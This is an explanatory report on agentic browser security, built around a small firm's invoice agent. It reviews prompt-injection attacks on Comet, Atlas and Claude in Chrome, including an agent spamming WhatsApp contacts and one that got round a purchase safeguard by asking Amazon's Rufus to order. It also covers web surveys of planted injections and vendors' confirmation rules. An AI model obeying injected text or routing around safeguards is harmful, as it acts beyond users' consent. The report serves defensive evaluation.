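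In the University of Washington's comparison, browsers that gave agents fewer permissions "were generally safer". Firefox AI Mode was the least risky and the most limited. The small firm could use it to summarise a supplier's message but not to pay the bill. Any browser agent that can do both needs the permissions that put a product in the riskier group.

Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the more restricted products. Others can check the method, however, because the researchers published their prompts and test pages. A firm should repeat such tests on the version it plans to use, because these products change. OpenAI shut down Atlas on 9 August 2026, and Gemini could not type into pages until late January, just as the official experiments were starting.

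### Leaks that need no hostile instruction

An agent can also break the separation between sites while doing what the user asked. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that tests for violations of the policy. Existing agentic browsers violated it frequently, both under attack and in ordinary use. Better resistance to prompt injection would not by itself stop the violations in ordinary use.

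An agent's choices on one site can reveal something about what it saw on another, even if no data moves between the pages. *AgentTell* (2026) measures this leak with six models over 9,760 sessions. The test sites contain no hostile content and never request the secret, and the same-origin policy stays intact. Suppose the invoice agent sees a low bank balance and then picks the longest payment terms on a supplier's site. The supplier could guess that the firm is short of cash. Scanning the agent's outgoing text for account details wouldn't catch this, because the agent never typed the balance anywhere.

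Memory creates a similar problem, because some products mix what they read on different sites. Near the end of the Washington experiments, Comet could list all the animals that Alice liked, drawing on past conversations and pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a false statement on a malicious page could enter that memory too, even if the page gives the agent no instructions. For example, if a user has visited a fake bank site, the agent may later give the fake site's phone number as the bank's. An agent that remembered a false account number for a supplier could do more direct damage. Starting each payment job with an empty memory reduces this risk, if the product doesn't bring back earlier chats.

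### Attacks on browsers in everyday use

The problem came to wide attention with Perplexity's Comet. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave, described a prompt injection attack in which instructions hidden in a Reddit comment led Comet's agent to leak a one-time login code e-mailed to the user. Text on a public page could thus start actions in the user's private accounts. Brave concluded, as Iqbal quotes it, that the web's rules for separating sites become "effectively useless" once an agent follows such instructions. Brave makes a competing browser with its own AI assistant, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, but later studies by others found the same weakness.

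One of these came from the security firm Trail of Bits, whose *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft and confusion between login sessions in products the firm did not name because the vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure. Ordinary fraud also worked against Comet. Iqbal describes an experiment in which researchers asked it to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it placed the order within seconds, using the user's stored card and address, without checking with the user. Like the invoice with a swapped account number, the fake shop needed no injected command.

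On 5 August 2026, the security company Zenity presented broader findings at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, reporting more than 20 flaws in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. According to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026), attackers could use the flaws to download internal files, take over a password manager or make purchases on Amazon. Zenity sells security products for AI agents and announced a $125 million funding round in the same post as its conference recap (Zenity, 2026). Its demonstrations are evidence that particular attacks worked, but they don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

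In one demonstration, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter linked from a post on X. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions. The agent then opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and sent every contact a message inviting them to sign up too, so the attack could spread. The task didn't require WhatsApp, but no fixed rule limited the agent to the sites it needed. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* stresses that the attack needed no software vulnerability, because every action used abilities that OpenAI had intended Atlas to have.

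Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* reports that in a second demonstration, Atlas added a delivery address to a logged-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the order. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus, which had not been hacked, did so because the request looked like it came from the customer.

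OpenAI's safeguard worked when the agent tried to complete a purchase itself, but it did not cover the agent asking another assistant to make the purchase. The invoice agent could have the same gap if the bank's website offers an assistant that can make payments. A rule that keeps the agent from pressing "Pay" would not keep it from asking that assistant to pay, whereas a spending limit set at the bank would apply whichever assistant submitted the payment.

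Zenity told OpenAI about the Atlas attacks in January 2026. In August, OpenAI told the press that it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, and that the strengthened protections also covered the browser features of its new ChatGPT app. But SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the findings remained unpatched and had no easy fix, because the attack relied on the agent's basic ability to read pages and act across accounts. Both accounts could be partly right, since an update can block a demonstrated attack and still leave the underlying ability in place. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the press coverage includes an independent retest, so buyers have no outside confirmation that the newer app resists the same attacks.

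SecurityWeek also describes an attack on Claude in Chrome that arrived by e-mail and only required the user to ask for a summary of recent messages. It could expose the contents of the inbox, share the user's Google Drive files with the attacker, and take over Slack and X accounts by reading verification codes sent by e-mail. Zenity reported the attack in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified the report as "informative", a label that vulnerability-reporting programmes generally use for information that doesn't call for an immediate fix. The attack closely resembles the risk in the invoice agent's second step, when it opens a supplier's message in a logged-in mailbox.

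Zenity's researchers said that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products they tested and that the others were easier to compromise. They argue that developers should build fixed barriers instead of leaving the model to decide whether an action is safe, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*. Zenity sells such controls, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. But university researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner also call for protections in the browser's architecture, and their reasoning doesn't depend on Zenity's results.

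### A malicious extension

All of these attacks reach the agent through something it reads on a page or in a message. In September 2026, researchers described another route, called BragJack. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that malicious browser extensions could manipulate the trusted agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

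A malicious extension is already in the browser, so the agent could be at risk even on a legitimate site, and accepting mail only from known suppliers would not help. But the attacker first has to get the extension installed, which a firm can control more easily than what strangers write. The firm's IT administrators can keep a short list of approved extensions, or give the agent a separate browser profile with only the extensions it needs. The map of the agent's attack surface should list installed extensions alongside the webmail and the bank.

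### How common hostile pages are

Demonstrations don't show how likely a firm's agent is to encounter an injection on the open web. Two companies looked for injections there in early 2026 and each found real attempts, but they didn't count victims.

Google published the larger search in April. It used Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers searched for familiar phrases, such as text telling an AI to ignore its instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. These later stages were needed because most of the phrase matches were harmless, including research papers and articles about prompt injection.

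Much of the rest was not an attack on the user either. Some site owners had planted jokes that changed an assistant's tone, while others wanted assistants to include useful context in summaries, promote their business or stay away from the site. Google also found a few attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It did not see significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

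The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000, and the percentage is little help in estimating the danger to one user. The search could also miss injections with unusual wording, which careful attackers would probably use.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026, is more alarming. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, searched the data that the company's systems collect about web traffic and threats. It counted 22 techniques that attackers had used to build or hide injected text. It also found pages intended to trigger unauthorised payments, leak sensitive information or destroy data, and concluded that attackers were actively using prompt injection.

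Unit 42 counted 22 techniques, not 22 attacks, pages or victims. It graded each case by the attacker's intent because it had little information about which attempts succeeded. A page that asks an agent to send money therefore gets a high grade even if no agent has obeyed it. The team's leading example is a page for a scam advertisement, with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against an ad-checking system in actual use.

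The two reports differ more in tone than in findings. Both found people planting injections on live sites, some with harmful aims, and neither established that an agent had carried out a harmful instruction. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many agents read those pages, what access the agents had and what they did next. Vendors and users hold most of that information.

For the invoice agent, email is a more important attack channel than the web, and even a complete count of hostile web pages would not cover it. Google's search used Common Crawl, which skips sites that require a login, so it left out most social media and all private mailboxes. An attacker who wants money from one particular firm can email it an invoice instead of planting a page and waiting for the agent to find it.

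## What the developer documentation says about permissions and confirmations

A firm can't stop strangers from e-mailing its agent, so security depends heavily on what the agent may do with a message before a person looks at it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules on this for developers who build agents on their models. Buyers can also use these rules to see which protections the vendor provides and which the developer has to build. The wording changes every few months, so the date of a copy matters.

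### OpenAI's three levels of permission

OpenAI's instructions for connecting a model to a browser or desktop (copy of 23 November 2026) contain the most detailed rules, which divide risky actions into three levels.

| Level | What the agent must do | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | Leave the step to the person, even if the person would approve it | The final step of changing a password; getting past a safety barrier, such as a browser's security warning or a paywall |
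| Always confirm | Ask immediately before acting, whatever the original request allowed | Deleting data; changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access; solving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep programs out); installing or running newly downloaded software; sending, posting or submitting anything to a third party for the user; changing notification subscriptions; confirming financial transactions; changing system settings; medical-care actions |
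| Pre-approval | Go ahead if the original request explicitly allowed it, otherwise ask just before acting | Log-ins on websites included in the request; age checks; permission pop-ups from the browser and "are you sure?" warnings from other parties; uploading, moving or renaming files; putting code the model wrote into tools; sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

Most actions in the third level are easy to reverse or fairly harmless. Uploading a file is an exception, because nobody can take the file back. OpenAI partly covers this with a separate rule that the agent must confirm before sharing data in a way that changes who can see it, unless the user's request gave narrow, specific consent.

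The agent should do as much safe work as it can and wait until just before a risky action to ask for confirmation, explaining what it is about to do, what the risk is and how it will use the data. In the invoice job, it would find the invoice and open the bank's payment page before asking anything, so that the person can check the actual payee and amount instead of approving only a plan. OpenAI's sample instructions for the model also let it combine several risky actions in one question, if all of them are imminent and well defined.

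Sensitive data is the exception to asking late. OpenAI counts typing such data into a form as transmission, so the agent must have permission before it types, not just before it presses "Submit". This is sensible because a web page can read a field during typing, so a fake bank page could capture the data before the agent reached the button. OpenAI also counts visiting a web address that contains sensitive data as transmission.

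The list of sensitive data includes contact details, financial information, passwords and one-time codes. The agent may use only values that the user has provided or explicitly authorised, and may never guess them. If a supplier's bank details count as financial information, the invoice agent would need authorisation to take the account number from an e-mail. The firm could avoid this question by giving the agent the number from its own records, which would also protect against an invoice with a swapped account number.

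OpenAI's rule that text on a page can't grant permission also applies to material the user pastes or uploads. If the bookkeeper pastes a supplier's e-mail into the request, only the bookkeeper's own words count as instructions. When the agent sees something that looks like a prompt injection, it should stop, tell the user and ask how to proceed.

OpenAI tells developers to apply these rules in their own program and in the environment where the agent acts. It says instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them." OpenAI supplies text that developers can paste into the model's instructions, but a developer who does only that is relying on the model to follow the rules.

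### Anthropic's shorter list and its classifiers

In its developer documentation (copy of 23 October 2026), Anthropic recommends four precautions. Three concern isolation, sensitive data and a list of permitted sites. The fourth is to have a person confirm decisions that might have "meaningful real-world consequences" and anything that requires affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies, completing financial transactions or agreeing to terms of service.

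Anthropic's documentation has no levels and no list of e-mails, downloads or log-ins, so the developer has to decide whether telling a supplier that its bill has been paid counts as a meaningful consequence. Anthropic generally advises keeping login information away from the model, but further down the same documentation, Anthropic (copy of 28 October 2026) explains how to put a username and password in the prompt if the model has to log in. Anthropic adds a warning that working in logged-in applications raises the risk from prompt injection.

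Anthropic advises developers to check before each action in a batch, but they can also turn on a setting that limits Claude to one computer action per turn. Anthropic offers this setting for programs that can't handle batches, but it would also make approvals simpler to build, because no other action would be waiting while one is reviewed. The agent would be slower, because every click would need another exchange with the model.

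Anthropic's classifiers scan tool results for possible injections and are on by default. A developer has to contact Anthropic's support team to opt out, so nobody can switch them off by accident in a configuration file. But a firm that buys a product built on Claude can't see whether the product's developer has opted out, and would have to ask.

Anthropic has changed its description of what happens after a classifier finds something. In the copy of 14 September 2025, it wrote that the classifiers would steer the model to "ask for user confirmation before proceeding with the next action". By October 2026, the wording was "check whether the instruction really came from you before acting on it".

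Suppose the supplier's e-mail contains a planted order to change the payee, and a classifier flags it. Under the 2025 wording, the model should stop and ask the bookkeeper, who would then learn of the suspected attack. Under the 2026 wording, the model should first work out whether the bookkeeper gave the order, and it may do so by looking back through the conversation. If it correctly concludes that the bookkeeper didn't, the attack fails without interrupting anyone. If it wrongly concludes that the bookkeeper did, the bookkeeper may never learn about the classifier's warning. The new wording returns this decision to the model, which can't always tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

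The documentation doesn't explain the change or give figures on how it affected attacks. The change may be justified, since many alarms are probably false and an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. Anthropic still warns that the protection is a poor fit where there is no person in the loop, which suggests that the model may sometimes ask the user. A developer who wants the 2025 behaviour should write the program so that it asks the user.

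### Google's safety decision

Google's safety system returns a "safety decision" on a proposed action, which can be "require_confirmation". In the 13 May 2026 copy of its documentation, Google told developers that they must then ask the end user before carrying out the action, and that its terms of service did not allow them to bypass such requests. The sample code printed the system's explanation in red, waited for a yes or no, and ended the run if the answer was no.

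Google made these checks adjustable on 24 June, when it added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash with configurable safety policies and prompt injection detection, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API docs updates* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. The next day, Google renamed the setting for overriding the policies to "disabled_safety_policies" and added a warning that the system may still ask for confirmation after a developer disables a policy, so every application must be able to handle the request.

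The copy of 7 September 2026 lists seven policies. Google has one each for:

- payments, retail checkout and regulated goods
- changes to health, financial or government records
- e-mails, chat messages and drafts
- new accounts
- changes to files, data sharing and deletion
- cookie banners and privacy prompts
- terms of service and other contracts

None of them covers logging in to an existing account. The payment policy may block an action instead of requiring confirmation, so the invoice agent might be unable to pay unless the developer disables that policy.

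Prompt injection detection is off unless the developer turns it on. When enabled, it scans each screenshot for hidden hostile instructions and blocks execution if it finds any. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* correctly describes both the confirmations and the detection as optional, but only the confirmations are on by default. Google also uses adversarial training, which means training the model on examples of attacks. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that Google had not published research or test results to support its claims about this training.

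The sentence about the terms of service is missing from the September copy. Google Cloud's version still had it on 30 August, and in it Google told developers they were "not permitted to bypass requests for human confirmation". Removing the sentence from the guide doesn't change the contract, and developers should read the terms that apply to the service they use. But someone who read only the September page would not know that a contractual rule existed.

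Google also gives developers sample safety instructions for the model's prompt, which are much stricter than the seven built-in policies. The model must ask before it logs in to any account, downloads or saves a file from the web, moves the user's data between systems, sends a message or completes a payment, among other things. It should take any action not on the list without asking.

The sample's instructions on CAPTCHAs are hard to follow. They say that the model must never try to solve one, but also that it must ask the user to confirm before doing so. A developer would have to decide whether confirmation lets the agent solve the CAPTCHA or means that the user will solve it. OpenAI allows the agent to solve a CAPTCHA after the user confirms.

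### Who enforces each safeguard

Similar promises can depend on very different things. The table sorts the safeguards by who has to make them work.

| Vendor | The trained model | The vendor's service | The developer's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sample confirmation rules, if the developer adds them to the prompt | Safety checks attached to some mouse-and-keyboard requests | The three permission levels, limits on sites and actions, and questions to the user |
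| Anthropic | Training to resist injections; the decision on what to do after a classifier's warning | Classifiers that scan tool results, on by default | Confirmation of consequential actions, before each action in a batch |
| Google | Adversarial training; sample safety instructions, if the developer adds them | Safety decisions, on by default; injection detection, off by default | The question to the user, and refusal to carry out a blocked action |

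The safeguards in the first column are the weakest, because text that misleads the model can also lead it to ignore its safety instructions. A safeguard in the vendor's service doesn't depend on the model's reasoning in the same way. That service can flag a request or withhold the next one, but the developer's program does the clicking in the firm's browser. A confirmation therefore protects the firm only if the developer's code waits for an answer.

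It is hard to determine in code what an action means. If the model outputs a left click at a certain point on the screen, the output doesn't identify that point as the bank's "Pay" button. Google's newer models write a short statement of intent for each action, but a misled model could describe the action wrongly.

OpenAI shows a stronger method in a small sample program (copy of 27 November 2026). The model has to open the pickup details for a parcel, and the program permits only screenshots and a left click inside the borders of one control. The program looks up the control's position on the page instead of trusting the model's description, and checks it again just before clicking because the page may have moved. A developer could use the same method for the bank's "Pay" button, but have a click there trigger a question to the bookkeeper.

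A "confirmation" in code need not involve a person. In another OpenAI sample, the model fills in a visitor badge, and a function called "confirm" approves each step using a fixed rule that accepts only the name Mira and the form's own controls. That is a good safeguard for the sample, and arguably better than asking a tired person. But a buyer who hears that an agent "confirms every action" should find out who or what confirms them.

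Developers can also limit which actions an agent can take. OpenAI's browser tools let them choose which operations to offer, and Anthropic's and Google's settings let them disable individual actions. Google's example removes clicking and adds a tool for handing control back to the user.

Connected tools can be an exception to the rule that every action passes through the developer's program. When a developer connects a remote server through the Model Context Protocol, OpenAI's service calls that server itself. The developer's program receives a request to approve or stop the call only if the integration requires approval. If the firm connected its accounting software this way, a check on mouse clicks would not cover calls to that software.

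### When a program acknowledges a warning for the user

OpenAI's service can attach a "pending safety check" to a request for mouse or keyboard actions. The developer's program must acknowledge the check before the conversation can continue. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer using the older computer-use-preview model reported that the service rejected his program's next message because the program had not acknowledged a check. One of the checks warned of instructions that might lead the application to perform malicious or unauthorised actions. He asked how to stop the error or have the model ignore it and continue.

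His question is understandable, because the warning appeared to him as an error in his program. The easiest fix is to acknowledge every check automatically, and at least one company distributes code that does so. Steel, which rents out cloud browsers, provides starter programs in four programming languages in *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* (copy of 28 October 2026), and all of them acknowledge OpenAI's safety checks without asking anyone.

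Steel says that its default of acknowledging checks automatically suits a demonstration but not production, and that a real deployment should show each check to a person. In two of the starters, the developer can turn off automatic acknowledgement with a single setting. The program then raises an error when a check arrives, so the developer still has to write the code that asks a person.

Steel's suggestions for adapting the starters include saving a login so that the agent begins on a logged-in page. A developer who did this without changing the safety setting could end up with an agent that works in a real mailbox and dismisses every warning. The agent would pass ordinary tests, because the task would finish without errors. OpenAI would have issued the warnings, and its records would contain acknowledgements that no person gave.

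Steel's programs send the acknowledgement to OpenAI in the same message as the screenshot taken after the action, so the program has already clicked by the time OpenAI receives it. OpenAI's service can then refuse to continue the conversation, but it can't undo a payment. A developer who wants a person to decide must read the pending checks before carrying out the action.

OpenAI's parcel sample takes the safer default and stops when a check is pending. Its guide says to add a human approval step only when the application can handle one. Google's September sample is closer to Steel's. The function that should ask the user prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" every time, with a comment that it could return "TERMINATE" instead. The program then reports to Google that the user has acknowledged the decision. This is obviously a placeholder for the developer to replace, but the May version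 had a working yes-or-no question in the same place. Google's main sample loop doesn't handle safety decisions, so a developer also has to notice the separate example and add it.

### Why scripts need different controls

Code execution, which OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, changes where a developer can put a check. The developer's program receives mouse and keyboard actions as separate items and can stop before any of them, but it receives code as a single script. For the invoice job, one script might open the bank's page, fill in the payee and amount, press "Pay" and read the receipt. If the program asks for confirmation only before running the script, that one confirmation covers all of these steps. Once the script is running, any further check has to happen inside the runtime, the environment that executes it.

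OpenAI's example code prints each script and waits for someone to type "yes" before running it, though few bookkeepers could judge a script by reading it. OpenAI calls this prompt a conservative demonstration and says that removing it doesn't supply the controls a real product needs.

OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions in the runtime and in the helpers, the functions that a script may call. For the invoice agent, a developer could write a "make payment" function that takes a payee and an amount. Each time the script called it, the function would compare the account number with the firm's records, show the payee and amount to the bookkeeper, and submit the payment only after the bookkeeper approved it.

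This works only if the script has no other way to pay. OpenAI's browser example gives scripts direct control of the page, so a script could bypass the payment function and click "Pay" itself. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold direct control on the bank's site or enforce the limit somewhere the script can't reach, such as at the bank. OpenAI also warns that two common ways of restricting code inside a program, Node.js's "vm" module and a reduced set of Python commands, are not security boundaries. The containers and network limits it recommends reduce the damage a script can do, but they don't detect a payment to the wrong supplier on a permitted site.

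Pending safety checks don't appear to fill this gap, because OpenAI's documentation mentions them only for the mouse-and-keyboard tool. A script reaches the developer's program as an ordinary function call, and the sample loop for scripts runs it and returns the output without handling pending checks. OpenAI may screen these conversations in ways it doesn't describe, but a developer who switches from the mouse-and-keyboard tool to scripts should assume these warnings will stop, and should build in their own pauses.

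OpenAI has recently made the alternatives to code execution easier to use. On 2 October 2026, its guide began with code execution and called it "the recommended approach". By 27 November, the guide began with ready-made toolsets for controlling a screen or a browser, which can run an approval function before an action. OpenAI still recommended code execution for GPT-6 Astra to developers who manage the loop themselves, but the badge sample ran a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, through the browser toolset. For a payment agent, the toolset's separate actions are worth the extra exchanges with the model, because the developer can require approval before the action that spends money.

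### Counting the pauses in the invoice job

The invoice agent example shows how much the three sets of rules differ. The table assumes that the firm mentioned both websites in its request and asked for the payment and the e-mail.

| Step | OpenAI's rules | Google's sample instructions | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in to the webmail | Pre-approval is enough | Ask | Developer's judgement |
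| 2. Download the invoice | Not listed | Ask | Developer's judgement |
| 3. Save it to the accounts folder | Pre-approval is enough to move a file | Can share the question at step 2 | Developer's judgement |
| 4. Log in to the bank | Pre-approval is enough | Ask | Developer's judgement |
| 5. Type the payee's details | Ask, unless the request approved this use of the data | Go ahead, according to Google's own example | Developer's judgement |
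| 6. Submit the payment | Always ask | Ask | Ask |
| 7. E-mail the supplier | Always ask | Ask | Developer's judgement |
| Pauses | 2, or 3 with a vague request | At least 5 | 1, plus whatever the developer adds |

No wording of the original request removes OpenAI's two pauses, but the agent might ask the bookkeeper about both actions at once if the e-mail is ready when it asks about the payment. There could also be more pauses, because OpenAI separately advises developers to keep a person in the loop for "authenticated flows". That could mean the whole session at the bank, although OpenAI's permission levels let pre-approval cover the log-in.

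Google's count of five pauses could also rise. The sample instructions list moving data between systems and revealing bank account numbers among the actions that need confirmation, and the agent does both when it copies the supplier's details into the bank's form. But the instructions also include an example in which the model enters the recipient and amount before stopping to ask. Google's built-in policies would probably produce fewer pauses than the sample instructions, because the policies cover the payment and the e-mail but not the log-ins. Saving the invoice might trigger the policy on file changes.

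If the firm pays 20 invoices a week, OpenAI's minimum is 40 approvals and Google's is 100. The extra 60 take time and may make the bookkeeper less attentive to the important ones. They also add little protection in this job. The bookkeeper expects the agent to log in to the bank, so a request to do so would look normal even during an attack, and if the browser is already logged in, the agent won't need to ask. In Zenity's demonstration against ChatGPT Atlas, the agent misused a WhatsApp account that was already open, which a rule about sending messages could have stopped but a rule about log-ins would not.

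Asking the user before a download is also a weak safeguard. The bookkeeper would see a file name and perhaps a sender, but an attack can be in the text of the e-mail, which the model has already read. Asking is more useful when the agent might download software, and OpenAI covers that case by asking the user before the agent runs anything newly downloaded.

The payment pause protects the most if the question shows the account number and the amount from the bank's form. If the agent asked only "Pay the supplier's invoice?", the bookkeeper would approve the payment whether or not an attacker had changed the payee. The e-mail pause guards against the agent sending the firm's records to a stranger.

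OpenAI's rule on typing adds a third pause if the request is vague. It is the only one of these rules that would interrupt the agent before it filled in a form on a fake bank page. A firm can avoid the extra question by stating in the request which details the agent may give to which bank. The developer's program should then check the site's address before it lets the agent type, because a model that mistakes a fake page for the bank's will apply the permission to the fake page.

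What enforces the pauses matters more than how many there are. Google's five pauses come from text in the model's prompt, so a successful injection could remove all of them at once. OpenAI's two pauses would still happen even if an injection misled the model, provided the developer had built them into the program and not just pasted OpenAI's sample text into the prompt.

Two of the vendors would also advise against parts of this job. Google recommends avoiding computer use for critical decisions, sensitive data and actions "where serious errors cannot be corrected". A bank transfer fits that last description. Anthropic advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that involve sensitive user information or need perfect precision.

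Anthropic's approach interrupts users the least and gives developers the most freedom. But two developers could both follow it and build very different agents, one that pauses only for the payment and another that pauses at every step. A buyer therefore learns little from a statement that a product follows Anthropic's guidelines. Buyers can learn more by asking the developer which actions make the agent stop, and whether the program or the model stops it in each case.

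## Permission settings in finished products, and when human approval protects

When a firm buys a finished agent, the vendor has already written the program that connects the model to the computer. The firm chooses from the settings the vendor provides, which cover how often the agent asks for approval, which sites and folders it can use, and which of these choices an administrator can lock. The defaults matter a great deal because they apply to everyone who never opens the settings.

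### Claude Cowork

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs code, uses a browser, works in folders that the user has connected, and reaches services such as Gmail through connectors, Anthropic's name for connected tools. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* (copy of 24 November 2026) describes three modes:

- **Manual:** Claude pauses for approval before it acts.
- **Auto:** an automated check reviews actions, lets those it considers safe go ahead and blocks the rest.
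- **Skip:** Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions.

Auto is becoming the default on individual and Team plans, while Enterprise plans mostly still start in Manual. A small firm on a Team plan will probably start in Auto unless its administrator chooses another mode.

Users can also set a permission for each connector tool, but its effect depends on the mode. "Needs approval" is the easiest setting to misread. In Manual, Claude asks before using such a tool. In Auto, the tool runs without asking the user unless the automated check flags the action, and in Skip it simply runs. "Always allow" removes even the automated check in Auto, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. That exception depends on the connector's description of its tools being truthful.

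To be asked about every e-mail in every mode, the firm would have to set the sending tool to "Always ask", an option Anthropic is still rolling out. This setting covers only that tool, so Claude might still send the message through the webmail page in a browser. The person's answer also replaces the automated check, so if the bookkeeper approves carelessly, the e-mail gets no second check.

In every mode, Claude must ask before it permanently deletes a file. Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can remove Auto mode, choose whether new tasks start in it, and require approval for connector tools that can change data.

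### What isolation protects

Cowork runs the agent's code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. The environment can't reach the firm's network and disappears when the session ends. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* (copy of 23 October 2026) explains that isolation protects the user's computer from the code that Claude runs, but doesn't limit what Claude can read or do through access the user has already granted. The same distinction applies to any sandboxed agent.

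Suppose a supplier's attachment contains malicious software and Claude opens it in the sandbox. The software can't attack the bookkeeper's laptop. But if Claude follows instructions in the supplier's e-mail to forward the firm's other invoices, it can do so through the mail connector, because the firm gave it that access and the sandbox isn't designed to restrict it.

Network limits have a similar gap. Cowork follows the firm's settings for outgoing connections when it runs code, but those settings don't apply to web search, page fetching or connected tools, including Claude in Chrome. An administrator who has blocked the sandbox from contacting unknown sites must restrict these other routes separately.

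Claude can also operate the desktop itself, without a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (copy of 9 November 2026), Claude asks before it uses each app, users can block apps, and Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default. A link clicked in a permitted mail app can still open in a browser the user never approved. Anthropic advises against giving this feature access to banking apps and doesn't offer it on Team or Enterprise plans.

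Cowork's cloud sessions share memory with the user's ordinary chats. For a payment job, the user can turn memory off, but only before sending the first message. Claude can also update a local folder's standing instructions during a session. If malicious text in an invoice caused Claude to change those instructions, they could affect later jobs in the same folder, so the firm should check the instructions from time to time.

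### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (copy of 12 November 2026) describes the same three modes for the company's browser extension, with Auto as the default when the side panel runs as a Cowork session. In Manual, the user can allow an action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. Even when the user has allowed everything on a website, Claude has to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, such as giving another application access to an account.

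Some actions are off limits even with the user's approval, including purchases and financial transactions, creating accounts, handling credit card data and changing system files. The invoice agent could find the bill and perhaps fill in the payment form, but the bookkeeper would have to submit the payment. This hand-off is stricter than OpenAI's developer rules, under which an agent may pay after confirmation.

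Anthropic also prohibits Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content". Its guide doesn't explain whether the trained model or a separate program enforces these prohibitions. Anthropic says comparable limits for desktop use come from training and instructions, and warns that they "aren't absolute".

The guide's statements about Skip mode are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic writes that Claude doesn't pause to ask in that mode, but also that sensitive entries, authorisations, permission changes and permanent deletions need explicit permission in every mode. A firm should test these exceptions with harmless examples before relying on them.

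These rules can loosen quickly. On 30 August, Anthropic prohibited the extension from permanently deleting files or messages. By 12 November, Claude could delete them with the user's approval.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, which had absorbed Operator, and its *ChatGPT agent* page now directs users to ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and doesn't use the logins in the user's own browser.

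OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (copy of 28 November 2026) separates permission to visit a site from permission to act there. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website. Users can instead let it review each address and ask only about suspicious ones, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Even on an allowed site, ChatGPT should ask again before an action that is hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as a payment.

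To log in, the user types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser, so the model never sees it. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing. These measures protect the password but not the account, because the agent can use the logged-in session afterwards, and the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. The firm should clear the bank site's data after each payment run.

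On 22 July, OpenAI limited the cloud browser to public pages, where it could not log in or pay. By November it had gained these abilities, and OpenAI's suggested tasks included reconciling invoices and updating accounting records.

An older safeguard, Operator's "watch mode", paused the agent on sensitive sites such as webmail if the user became inactive or left the page. The cloud browser, by contrast, keeps working after the user closes the computer and pauses only when it needs a login, information or a confirmation. That suits long jobs, but the agent may read the user's email while nobody is watching.

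OpenAI also lets its agent Codex work through a browser built into the desktop app, through an extension in the user's own Chrome, and in other desktop programs. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the same default applies there, and the agent asks before using a new website. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sharing personal information, purchases, deletions, changes to account permissions and sending messages as actions that need confirmation. Before sharing sensitive information, ChatGPT should explain what it will send, where and why. Users of the Chrome extension can turn off the questions about websites, but browser history is an exception with no "always allow" option, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*.

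Administrators have the most detailed controls. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* (copy of 19 November 2026) explains how to block every site except an approved list, stop uploads or downloads on particular sites, limit the agent to certain desktop programs, and prevent staff from saving "Always allow" choices. Administrators can also make a website approval expire once Codex finishes responding to one message. Staff can't override these restrictions.

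Putting policies in the wrong order can undo this work. OpenAI applies them from top to bottom, and a policy marked "Stops after match" makes the system skip every policy below it, including the firm's baseline. The administrator should check the result in OpenAI's preview, which shows it for a chosen user. The listed controls cover the desktop app, the Chrome extension and desktop programs, so a firm shouldn't assume that its site list also applies to the cloud browser.

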